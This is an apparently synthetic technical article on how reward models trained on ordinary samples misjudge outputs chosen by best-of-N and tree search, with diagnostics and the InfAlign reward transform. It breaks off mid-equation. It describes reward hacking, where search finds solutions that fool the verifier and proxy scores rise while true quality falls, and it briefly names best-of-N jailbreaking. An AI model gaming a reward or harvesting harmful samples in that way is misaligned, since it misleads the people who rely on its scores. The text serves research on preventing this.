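# Train-test mismatch in reward models for best-of-N and tree-search decoding

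## How reward models are trained and how best-of-N and tree search use them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a piece of text, usually an answer from a language model. The score stands in for a judgement of quality that would be slow or expensive to collect, such as an expert's rating. Developers use these scores during training to make the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, and after training to choose among its answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers to one question and the system returns the one with the highest score. In tree search, the system builds an answer piece by piece and keeps the pieces that score best.

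Most reward models are trained on ordinary answers, meaning single samples from a language model. Selection returns the highest-scoring answer in a batch, which is a different kind of text. A reward model can score ordinary answers accurately but misjudge the highest-scoring ones, and then the system returns a bad answer with a high score. This is one form of train-test mismatch, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used.

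### Policies, reward models and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. This distribution is the model's policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and generating one response means drawing one sample from it. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed starting policy whose samples serve as the standard of comparison. It is typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations.

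The reward model $r(x,y)$ is often a language model too. Developers remove its final output layer and put in one that produces a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. The training data are pairs. A rater, either a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the rater prefers $y_w$:

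$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Suppose the reward model gives two responses the scores 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response is then $\sigma(1.5 - 0.5) \approx 0.73$. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does prefer it and 1.31 if the rater picks the other response, in which case training pushes the two scores together or reverses them.

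Adding 10 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, this added constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 may belong to an excellent answer on one question and a mediocre one on another.

A process reward model can score an unfinished solution. It scores each reasoning step from the prefix ending at that step, which consists of the prompt and the steps written so far. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) gives the basic form as $r_t = \sigma(f(x, s_{1:t}))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $s_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ steps, $f$ is the trained network, and the score $r_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Training labels may be binary (the step is right or wrong) or graded. A common graded label is the share of completions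 from the prefix that reach a correct answer. With these labels, the step score estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer from that prefix.

### Training a policy against the score

Once a reward model exists, developers can train the policy to score well on it. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

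The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses from $\pi$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ moves probability onto responses that were rare under the reference policy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty helps preserve the reference policy's abilities and limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model.

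The exact solution to this problem is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which weights each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At $\beta = 0.5$, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The expectation in the objective is over single draws from $\pi$, so the objective does not account for what a system might later do with several draws.

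### Selecting finished and unfinished responses

Best-of-N leaves the policy's weights alone. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as three lines:

1. Draw $N$ responses to the prompt independently from the policy.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Drawing more samples raises the chance that the batch contains a good answer, but it does not ensure that the system picks it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between having a correct solution available and selecting it. That selection depends on the reward model's scores.

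Tree search brings the scores in earlier. Its simplest version is beam search:

1. Write several candidate first steps.
2. Score each resulting prefix.
3. Keep the few best prefixes, drop the rest, and write several next steps for each survivor.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then return the best one.

Monte Carlo tree search is more flexible because it can return to an earlier branch and divides its samples between branches with a high estimated value and branches it has rarely tried. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) reports that best-of-N usually uses models that score whole solutions, while tree search is usually guided by process reward models. This division is not strict. Zheng and colleagues report that early work used process reward models mainly to rank finished candidates.

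Both procedures are in current use. Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor, offers a best-of-N command that runs one task on several models and lets the user choose a result, so the selection is across models rather than among samples from one policy. The competitive-programming system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) writes solutions in parallel and returns the one that its own verification step scores highest. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses best-of-4 sampling to make training data, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares process reward models by having each select from 16 candidates. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) addresses the resources needed to run beam search.

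### The distribution of selected outputs

How far does best-of-N move the output away from an ordinary sample? The answer is exact under one assumption, and it needs a way of measuring reward that does not depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use the calibrated reward, which is the share of reference-policy responses to the same prompt that a response beats, with ties counting half:

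$$u(x,y) = P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big].$$

A response that scores above 90 of 100 reference samples, ties with 4 and scores below 6 has a calibrated reward $u$ of about 0.92. Because $u$ is a percentile rank within one prompt, the prompt-specific offset cancels, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves $u$ unchanged. But $u$ is not the probability that the response is correct, so on a hard problem a response with $u = 0.92$ may well be wrong, along with all the others. Probability calibration is a separate property, which holds when predicted success probabilities match observed success rates.

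Now let the $N$ samples come from the reference policy, and assume that no two responses tie. The calibrated reward of a single random sample is then uniform between 0 and 1, because by definition a fraction $t$ of samples has a rank below $t$. Best-of-N returns the sample with the largest $u$. That largest value lies below $t$ only if all $N$ values do, which happens with probability $t^N$. Differentiating gives a density of $N t^{N-1}$, where a single sample has density 1 at every rank. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its rank:

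$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y \mid x) = N \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, u(x,y)^{N-1}.$$

If the samples come from another policy, that policy replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula, both as the first factor and as the comparison group for $u$.

The KL divergence follows in two steps. It is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over selected outputs, which equals $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Under the density $N u^{N-1}$ the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so

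$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| | $N = 4$ | $N = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the very best response ($u = 1$) | 4 | 64 |
| Factor on a median response ($u = 0.5$) | 0.5 | about $7 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Average calibrated reward of the output, $N/(N+1)$ | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| Where half of all selected outputs come from | top 16% of samples | top 1.1% of samples |
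| KL divergence | 0.64 nats | 3.17 nats |

Increasing $N$ from 4 to 64 adds only about 2.5 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$. The change in the rank of the selected response is large, however, since at $N = 64$ a median response has practically no chance of being selected.

The average calibrated reward is also the win rate of best-of-N over the reference policy, meaning how often a best-of-N output scores higher than an ordinary sample under the same reward model. The derivation doesn't depend on the reward model's quality. If the model gave each response a random number, the win rate at $N = 64$ would still be 98.5% by its own scores, and the KL divergence would still be 3.17 nats. Determining whether the selected outputs are better requires a reference label, which is a more trusted measure such as a checked answer or an expert's rating.

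The assumption of no ties fails in practice, sometimes badly. Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Best-of-N returns the good output with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, and the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at $N = 64$ and keeps growing with $N$. The formula is nearly exact when the probability $\delta$ of the most likely response is small enough that $N^2 \delta$ is far below 1, because the same response then seldom turns up twice. At $N = 64$, this means a $\delta$ well under 1 in 4,096. Long free-form answers can meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers cannot. A checker that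 scores every solution as right or wrong also produces ties, however varied the solutions are.

### Three mismatches

A system that trains a policy, fits a reward model and then selects outputs by their scores can have a mismatch in one or more of three places.

One mismatch is in the policy, which developers train to produce good single samples but deploy with a procedure that selects among several. Selection can favour a less consistent policy. Suppose policy A always writes answers of quality 6, while policy B writes an answer of quality 9 three times in ten and of quality 4 otherwise. B's average is 5.5, so training on single samples favours A. With best-of-4 and a perfect scorer, B averages 7.8, while A still averages 6. Balashankar and colleagues prove that standard training can correct this mismatch if developers first transform the reward to suit the selection procedure.

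The mismatch can also come from the reward model, when developers fit it on typical outputs but selection relies on its scores for extreme ones. Similarly, an employer might find that a written test predicts job performance well among current staff, then use it to choose the top scorer from 500 applicants and hire someone who bought the answers. Liu and colleagues note that good prediction under the training distribution does not guarantee good prediction under the distribution that optimization produces. Even rare errors can cause this problem. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that leads the reward model to score it above all unflawed responses. Ordinary sampling returns such a response 0.1% of the time, and a test on 300 ordinary samples would probably contain none. Best-of-64 returns one 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Enough selection can lead to over-optimization,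 where the reward model's score keeps rising while the reference label stalls or falls.

Reward models are still usually judged by their average error on ordinary samples. Huang and colleagues base their theory on the mean squared difference between modelled and true reward over samples from the reference policy, but acknowledge that this may not be the tightest measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether mean squared error is the right measure of a reward model.

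The remaining mismatch concerns prefixes. A score for an unfinished response is a forecast based on a particular way of finishing it. The forecast can be wrong if the response is finished by a different policy from the one whose completions supplied the labels, or if the search itself changes the chance of success. For example, suppose 20% of ordinary completions from a prefix reach the right answer. A process reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the prefix a score of 0.2. But if the system draws eight completions and a reliable checker picks out a correct one whenever there is one, the chance of success from that prefix is 83%.

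## Finding out which mismatch is present

When best-of-N returns poor answers, the fault may lie in the policy, the reward model or the way the system uses the scores. Each fault needs a different repair, and repairing the wrong one may not help. Developers can tell them apart with a short series of checks. The easiest is to inspect how the system uses the scores, which requires no data.

### How the system uses the score

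Suppose a developer finds that a reward model's scores run too high and fits a correction that lowers them. Let $g_x$ be a strictly increasing function, possibly a different one for each prompt $x$. For any two responses to the prompt,

$$r(x,y_i) > r(x,y_j) \iff g_x\big(r(x,y_i)\big) > g_x\big(r(x,y_j)\big).$$

The highest-scoring response in a batch therefore still ranks first after the correction, so best-of-N returns the same text.

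Converting scores to the calibrated reward $u$ is a rescaling of this kind, so it cannot change a best-of-N winner either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) rescaled their reward models' scores only after running the experiments, and noted that the rescaling had no effect on best-of-N.

Rescaling matters when a system, such as policy training, uses the size of a score as well as its order. In policy training, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, doubling raises the factor for a one-point advantage from 7.4 to 55.

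Rescaling a reward model's scores to match observed accuracy can help when the system compares them with a threshold. For example, a reward model might give three candidate solutions scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40 as probabilities of being correct, when past solutions with these scores were correct 60%, 45% and 10% of the time. The system returns the highest-scoring candidate if its score is at least 0.75 and otherwise passes the problem to a person. With the raw scores, it returns the first candidate, which has a 40% chance of being wrong. With the corrected scores, the best candidate has only 0.60, so a person gets the problem. Without the threshold, best-of-3 returns the first candidate with either set of scores. If the second candidate is the correct one, no increasing rescaling can fix the error, because the ranking stays the same.

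Scale also matters when the system compares scores across prompts or combines them across steps or models. Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 10 and 8, and a second gives them 0.2 and 0.9. A has the higher total, 10.2 to 8.9. Dividing the first model's scores by 10 doesn't change how that model ranks the two responses, but it gives B the higher total, 1.7 to 1.2.

For plain best-of-N with a single reward model, a useful correction must change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. It can do this by using information that the score lacks, such as the response's length. It can also lower very high scores that new labels show to be suspect, but then it is no longer an increasing function of the score.

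### Error on selected outputs

A random validation set makes it hard to tell whether the reward model orders responses correctly near the top of the batch. At $N = 64$, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of ordinary samples, ranked by score, is $1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$. Among 1,000 randomly chosen validation responses, only about 10 fall in that top 1%, so accuracy on nearly half of what the system will return has to be estimated from about ten labels. If 80% of such responses are correct, an estimate of that rate from ten labels has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

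A reward model can look accurate on average and still fail on the highest-scoring responses. Suppose responses in the top 1% by score are correct only 30% of the time, because the reward model scores many wrong answers too highly, while those in the next 9% are correct 90% of the time. Across the whole top tenth, 84% of responses are correct, but best-of-64 selects a correct response only about 61% of the time.

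The remedy is to run the selection procedure on held-out prompts and label what it returns. A developer can then compare the winners' average score with their average reference label. Some gap will appear even when selection works well, because of the optimizer's curse, the upward bias in the score of an option chosen for having the highest score. Gao and colleagues give a simple model of it. Let the score equal true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with score $s$, the average true quality is

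$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of 64 responses has an average score of about 3.3 and an average true quality of about 1.7, so the scores overstate the improvement by a factor of two. Yet quality still rises with every increase in $N$, and halving all the scores would remove the gap without changing which response is selected. Inflated scores among winners are therefore weak evidence of a problem with the selection itself. A fall in quality as $N$ grows would be stronger evidence.

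Developers should also compare scores with labels among answers to the same prompt. A reward model that could only distinguish easy questions from hard ones would predict correctness well across a test set of mixed difficulty, but it would be useless for choosing among 64 answers to one question.

### A curve of quality against N from one pool

Measuring quality at many values of $N$ sounds expensive, since each value seems to need fresh batches and fresh labels. One pool of responses is enough. Draw $M$ responses to a prompt, score and label them all, and sort them from the lowest score to the highest. Now imagine choosing $N$ of them at random. The $i$-th lowest response wins if it is in the subset and the other $N-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. With no ties, that happens with probability

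$$w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}.$$

If $q_i$ is the reference label of the $i$-th response, the estimated quality of best-of-N on a prompt is $\sum_i w_i q_i$, and the developer averages this over prompts. The estimate is unbiased because a random subset of $N$ from $M$ independent draws is also a set of $N$ independent draws. If responses have tied scores, each gets the average label of the tied group.

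Take $M = 8$ and $N = 4$. There are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ subsets. The three lowest responses can never win, and the other five win in 1, 4, 10, 20 and 35 subsets, so the top response has a weight of exactly one half. Suppose the labels, from the lowest score to the highest, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, where 1 means correct. The reward model is mostly right here, but it gives its highest score to a wrong answer. Best-of-4 then has an estimated accuracy of $(4 + 10 + 20)/70 \approx 0.49$. The same eight labels give the rest of the curve:

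| | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the selected response | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Chance that the batch contains a correct response | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 |

The lower row is the policy's coverage, the probability that a batch of $N$ responses contains a correct one. With $c$ correct responses in the pool of $M$, coverage is $1 - \binom{M-c}{N}/\binom{M}{N}$, which can be computed without reward model scores. Comparing the two rows separates the policy's failures from the reward model's. At $N = 4$ the batch almost always contains a correct answer, but the reward model picks a wrong answer half the time. If coverage had also stayed near 0.5, a better reward model could have improved accuracy only slightly.

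Gao and colleagues credit the estimator to Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), who describe it in *WebGPT*, a report on a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. A cruder method draws batches from the pool with replacement. With eight responses and batches of four, 59% of batches drawn this way contain a duplicate and so behave like smaller batches.

The method works less well as $N$ approaches $M$, because the top response has weight $N/M$ and the effective sample size shrinks towards one label per prompt. A pool ten times the largest $N$ keeps that weight to at most 10%, and it need not require ten times as many labels. With $M = 640$ and $N = 64$, for example, the 64 highest-scoring responses carry over 99.8% of the weight, so a developer interested only in that $N$ can label those and skip the other 576. Developers can also use a small labelled set to choose $N$.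 Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

### The curves that revealed the problem

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published an early curve of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and trained reward models, which they called verifiers, to predict whether a solution was correct. For the training data, they sampled 100 solutions per problem and labelled each by its final answer. With 6-billion-parameter models, best-of-N accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the drop to larger searches eventually finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

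Taking a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions worked better than choosing the highest-scoring one. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. This fits the paper's explanation, since a vote can overrule a single solution with a mistakenly high score.

The same experiments exposed a fault in the policy. As Cobbe and colleagues trained the solution-writing model for more passes over its data, its single-attempt accuracy improved almost steadily. But coverage with 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply, because the model grew overconfident and its solutions less varied. They therefore stopped after two passes, although judging by single-attempt accuracy alone would have led them to train longer.

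Gao and colleagues turned the rise and fall into a measured law. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they held out 10,000 of these for validation. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose among $N$ responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and the gold model scored the choice. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence $\log N - (N-1)/N$, the gain in gold score followed

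$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty in policy training. They settled on the formula from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.) With made-up constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or $N \approx 1{,}400$, and the gain there is 1.25. At $N = 60{,}000$ the gain falls to 1.16. The decline is slow because $d$ grows slowly with $N$, so a test that compared only two nearby values of $N$ could easily miss it.

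Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, and more training data also reduced over-optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to proxies failing on responses unlike those they were trained on, which is the mismatch at issue here, but they did not test this interpretation separately. They also report weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss resist over-optimization about equally well, whatever their size. Validation loss may therefore help in choosing between reward models of the same kind, but it does not give the $N$ at which a particular one starts to fail.

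All these curves are averages over many prompts, and a handful of prompts can't locate a peak. On one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 responses, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses it selected one about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34 while the proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90. From 30,000 it selected a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

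The pattern also appears when the reference label is a checked answer instead of another reward model. In GSM8K experiments with several policies, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N accuracy first rose and then fell as $N$ grew. The reward model's score stayed high as accuracy fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak rises with the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, traced the curve with the subset estimator, and recorded each proxy's highest gold gain at any $N$ they tried. This peak gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log D}$, where $D$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, that form had an $R^2$ of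 0.992, against 0.990 for $\log D$ and 0.571 for a straight line in $D$. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is strong, but the choice between the two logarithmic forms is much less certain. With noisy labels, $\log D$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

Under either form, collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient fix. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplied the data by 500. A second gain of the same size would need about 1.2 billion comparisons if $\sqrt{\log D}$ held, and 150 million under $\log D$. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. They also apply to pairs of ordinary samples, so they don't show how much the same number of labels could help if developers labeled the responses that selection returns.

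### Unfinished responses and the choice of correction

A process reward model needs a different check, because a prefix has no final answer to label. The developer takes prefixes that the search kept, has the deployed policy finish each one many times, and compares the share of correct completions with the reward model's score. If the two differ, the developer repeats the test with the policy whose completions supplied the training labels. If the scores match that policy's results, the change of policy is probably the cause. Otherwise, the reward model is inaccurate even for its original policy, at least on the prefixes that the search keeps.

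Scores can also match the success rates of ordinary completions from the deployed policy and still mislead a search. The developer can detect this by running the full search from each prefix to complete the response. If the search's success rates rank the prefixes differently from the scores, the reward model is estimating the wrong quantity, even if its estimates of that quantity are accurate.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction to try |
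|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy improves while coverage falls | Training rewards the policy for single samples | Transform the reward before training the policy |
| Winners' scores are too high, but quality keeps rising with $N$ | Optimizer's curse or a poor score scale | Rescale scores used for thresholds or comparisons across prompts; leave best-of-N alone |
| Quality rises with $N$ and then falls, while coverage keeps rising | The reward model misorders the highest-scoring responses | Refit it on selected outputs, or limit selection |
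| Quality barely changes with $N$, while coverage rises | Scores carry little information within a prompt | Collect more within-prompt comparisons or replace the reward model |
| Step scores match the old policy's completions but not the new one's | A different policy finishes the response | Recalibrate the step scores for the new policy |
| Step scores match ordinary completions, but search success ranks prefixes differently | The score ignores the search that follows | Train the score to predict success under that search |

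## Calibrating and transforming the reward when training a policy for best-of-N

Training a policy on rewards can raise its single-attempt accuracy and lower its coverage, as longer training did for Cobbe and colleagues. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its coverage with 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The training objective caused this drop. A better reward model would not have prevented it, since the rewards came from running the tests.

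Balashankar and colleagues correct the objective by changing the reward. Their framework, InfAlign, covers any decoding procedure in principle. For best-of-N, the practical method is to convert each score to a rank among reference samples, then apply a function that gives more weight to differences near the top.

### The inference-time win rate

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the decoding procedure, and let $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ be the distribution of the responses it returns when it samples from the policy $\pi$. With best-of-4, $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is the distribution of the winner among four samples. The inference-time win rate is the probability that the trained policy's returned response scores higher than the reference policy's, with ties counting half:

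$$W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x) = P\big[r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big[r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big], \qquad y \sim \mathcal{T}_\pi,\; z \sim \mathcal{T}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

Both policies go through the same procedure, so a trained policy gets little credit for avoiding bad answers that best-of-4 would have discarded anyway. Training maximizes this win rate minus the usual penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Balashankar and colleagues apply the penalty to $\pi$ rather than to the selected outputs because people will also use the model for other tasks, with other decoding procedures.

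They prove in their Lemma 1 that ordinary KL-regularized training can solve this problem if it uses the right transformed reward $\mathcal{R}$, whatever the decoding procedure. The proof is short. Take the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and set

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The exact solution of ordinary training is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\mathcal{R}/\beta}$, and substituting this reward gives back $\pi^*$. This shows that a suitable reward exists, but a developer could write it down only by already knowing the optimal policy.

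Theorem 1 describes the reward more usefully. If small changes in the policy change the procedure's output probabilities smoothly, any optimal policy and its reward must satisfy two coupled equations:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\mathcal{R}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{R}(x,y) = \frac{\partial W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\bigg|_{\pi = \pi^*}.$$

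The right reward for a response is thus the rate at which the system's win rate would rise if the policy gave that response slightly more probability. Written out, the derivative is a sum over every response $z$ that the system could return:

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \sum_z \mathcal{C}(x,z)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{T}_\pi(z \mid x)}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\bigg|_{\pi=\pi^*},$$

where $\mathcal{C}(x,z)$ is the probability that $z$ beats a response returned by the same procedure from the reference policy.

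Applying the equations directly, by repeatedly computing the reward from the current policy and training the policy on that reward, is infeasible for a real language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over when computing the reward. Each round would also require another training run, and Balashankar and colleagues have no proof that the process would reach the optimum.

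When there is no selection, $\mathcal{T}_\pi = \pi$ and the equations have a simple solution, in which $\mathcal{R}$ reduces to the calibrated reward $u$. A developer who wants single samples to win as often as possible should therefore train on percentile ranks instead of raw scores. The practical method starts from this special case.

### Ranking, transforming and training

The method, InfAlign-CTRL (for "calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning"), has four steps:

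1. For each training prompt, draw $K$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. When the policy being trained produces a response, score it and compute the share $\hat{u}$ of the $K$ reference responses that it beats, counting ties as half.
3. Apply a function $\Phi$ chosen for the decoding procedure, giving the reward $\Phi(\hat{u})$.
4. Train on this reward with the usual KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

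Applying an increasing function $\Phi$ to the reward doesn't change which response best-of-N selects, but training on the transformed reward changes the policy. $\Phi$ determines whether the policy gains more reward by improving its mediocre answers or by producing more excellent ones.

How should a developer choose $\Phi$? Trying many functions on a language model would mean many training runs. Ranks make this unnecessary. Without ties, the calibrated reward of a reference sample is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, the policy and the reward model. Training to the optimum with $\Phi$ then turns this flat density into

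$$f(u) = \frac{e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{\Phi(v)/\beta}\,dv}.$$

Nothing in this formula depends on the language model. The decoding step also has to work through ranks alone. Balashankar and colleagues call a procedure calibrated if its output distribution has the form

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, g\big(\mathcal{C}_{r,\pi}(x,y)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}_{r,\pi}(x,y)$ is the response's percentile rank among samples from $\pi$ itself. Best-of-N has $g(u) = u^{N-1}$. For any such procedure, they prove that the win rate and the KL divergence after optimal training depend only on $\Phi$, $\beta$ and $g$.

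A developer can therefore test functions on a toy model whose "responses" are random numbers between 0 and 1 and whose reward is the number itself. Let $F(u)$ be the probability that one sample from the trained toy policy falls below $u$. Its best of $N$ samples falls below $u$ with probability $F(u)^N$, while the reference policy's best has density $N u^{N-1}$. The best-of-N win rate is then

$$W^{\mathrm{BoN}} = 1 - N\int_0^1 F(u)^N u^{N-1}\,du,$$

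which a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second.

### The functions for best-of-N and worst-of-N

On the toy model the coupled equations also become solvable. For best-of-N they are

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{N-1} v^{N-1}\,dv, \qquad f(u) \propto e^{\Phi(u)/\beta},$$

where $f$ is the density of $F$. Start with the untrained policy, $F(u) = u$, compute $\Phi$, use it to update $f$ and $F$, and continue until they stop changing. The first pass already gives the shape. At $N = 4$ the slope of $\Phi$ is $16u^6$, so moving a response from the bottom rank to the median adds about 0.02 to its reward, and moving it from the median to the top adds about 2.27. At $N = 1$ the slope is constant and the equation returns the calibrated reward itself, apart from a constant that has no effect.

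Exponential functions come close to these solutions and are easier to use:

$$\Phi_t(u) = \mathrm{sign}(t)\, e^{tu}.$$

In the toy calculations of Balashankar and colleagues, $e^{5u}$ did almost as well as the fixed-point function for best-of-2, and $e^{10u}$ did almost as well for best-of-4. Compare three responses under $e^{10u}$ and under the identity function, $\Phi(u) = u$:

| Calibrated reward $u$ | Identity | $e^{10u}$ | $e^{10u}$ divided by $e^{10}$ |
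|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 148 | 0.007 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 8,103 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 19,930 | 0.905 |

Under the identity, moving from the median to the 90th percentile raises the reward more than four times as much as moving from the 90th to the 99th. Under $e^{10u}$, the second move raises it about 1.5 times as much as the first. The last column removes the arbitrary scale. Switching to $e^{10u}$ without increasing $\beta$ or rescaling the reward would greatly weaken the KL penalty.

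For a fair comparison, the functions need to move the policy equally far, so the toy policies below all have a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the reference policy. Their results come from the formulas above. The comparison includes the logarithm because methods that imitate best-of-N use it.

| | $\Phi(u) = u$ | $\Phi(u) = \log u$ | $\Phi(u) = e^{10u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one sample is in the reference policy's top 1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 16% |
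| Win rate with one sample each | 85% | 85% | 79% |
| Win rate with best-of-4 each | 87% | 85% | 93% |

The exponential transform lowers single-sample quality but makes the policy produce excellent answers more often. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the system will draw several samples and pick the best one using a reliable score.

Worst-of-N reverses the problem. Suppose an attacker samples a chatbot $N$ times and keeps the most harmful answer, a technique called best-of-N jailbreaking. From the defender's side, the attacker returns the response with the lowest safety score, so $g(u) = (1-u)^{N-1}$. The fixed-point equation becomes

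$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 (1-v)^{N-1}\big(1-F(v)\big)^{N-1}\,dv,$$

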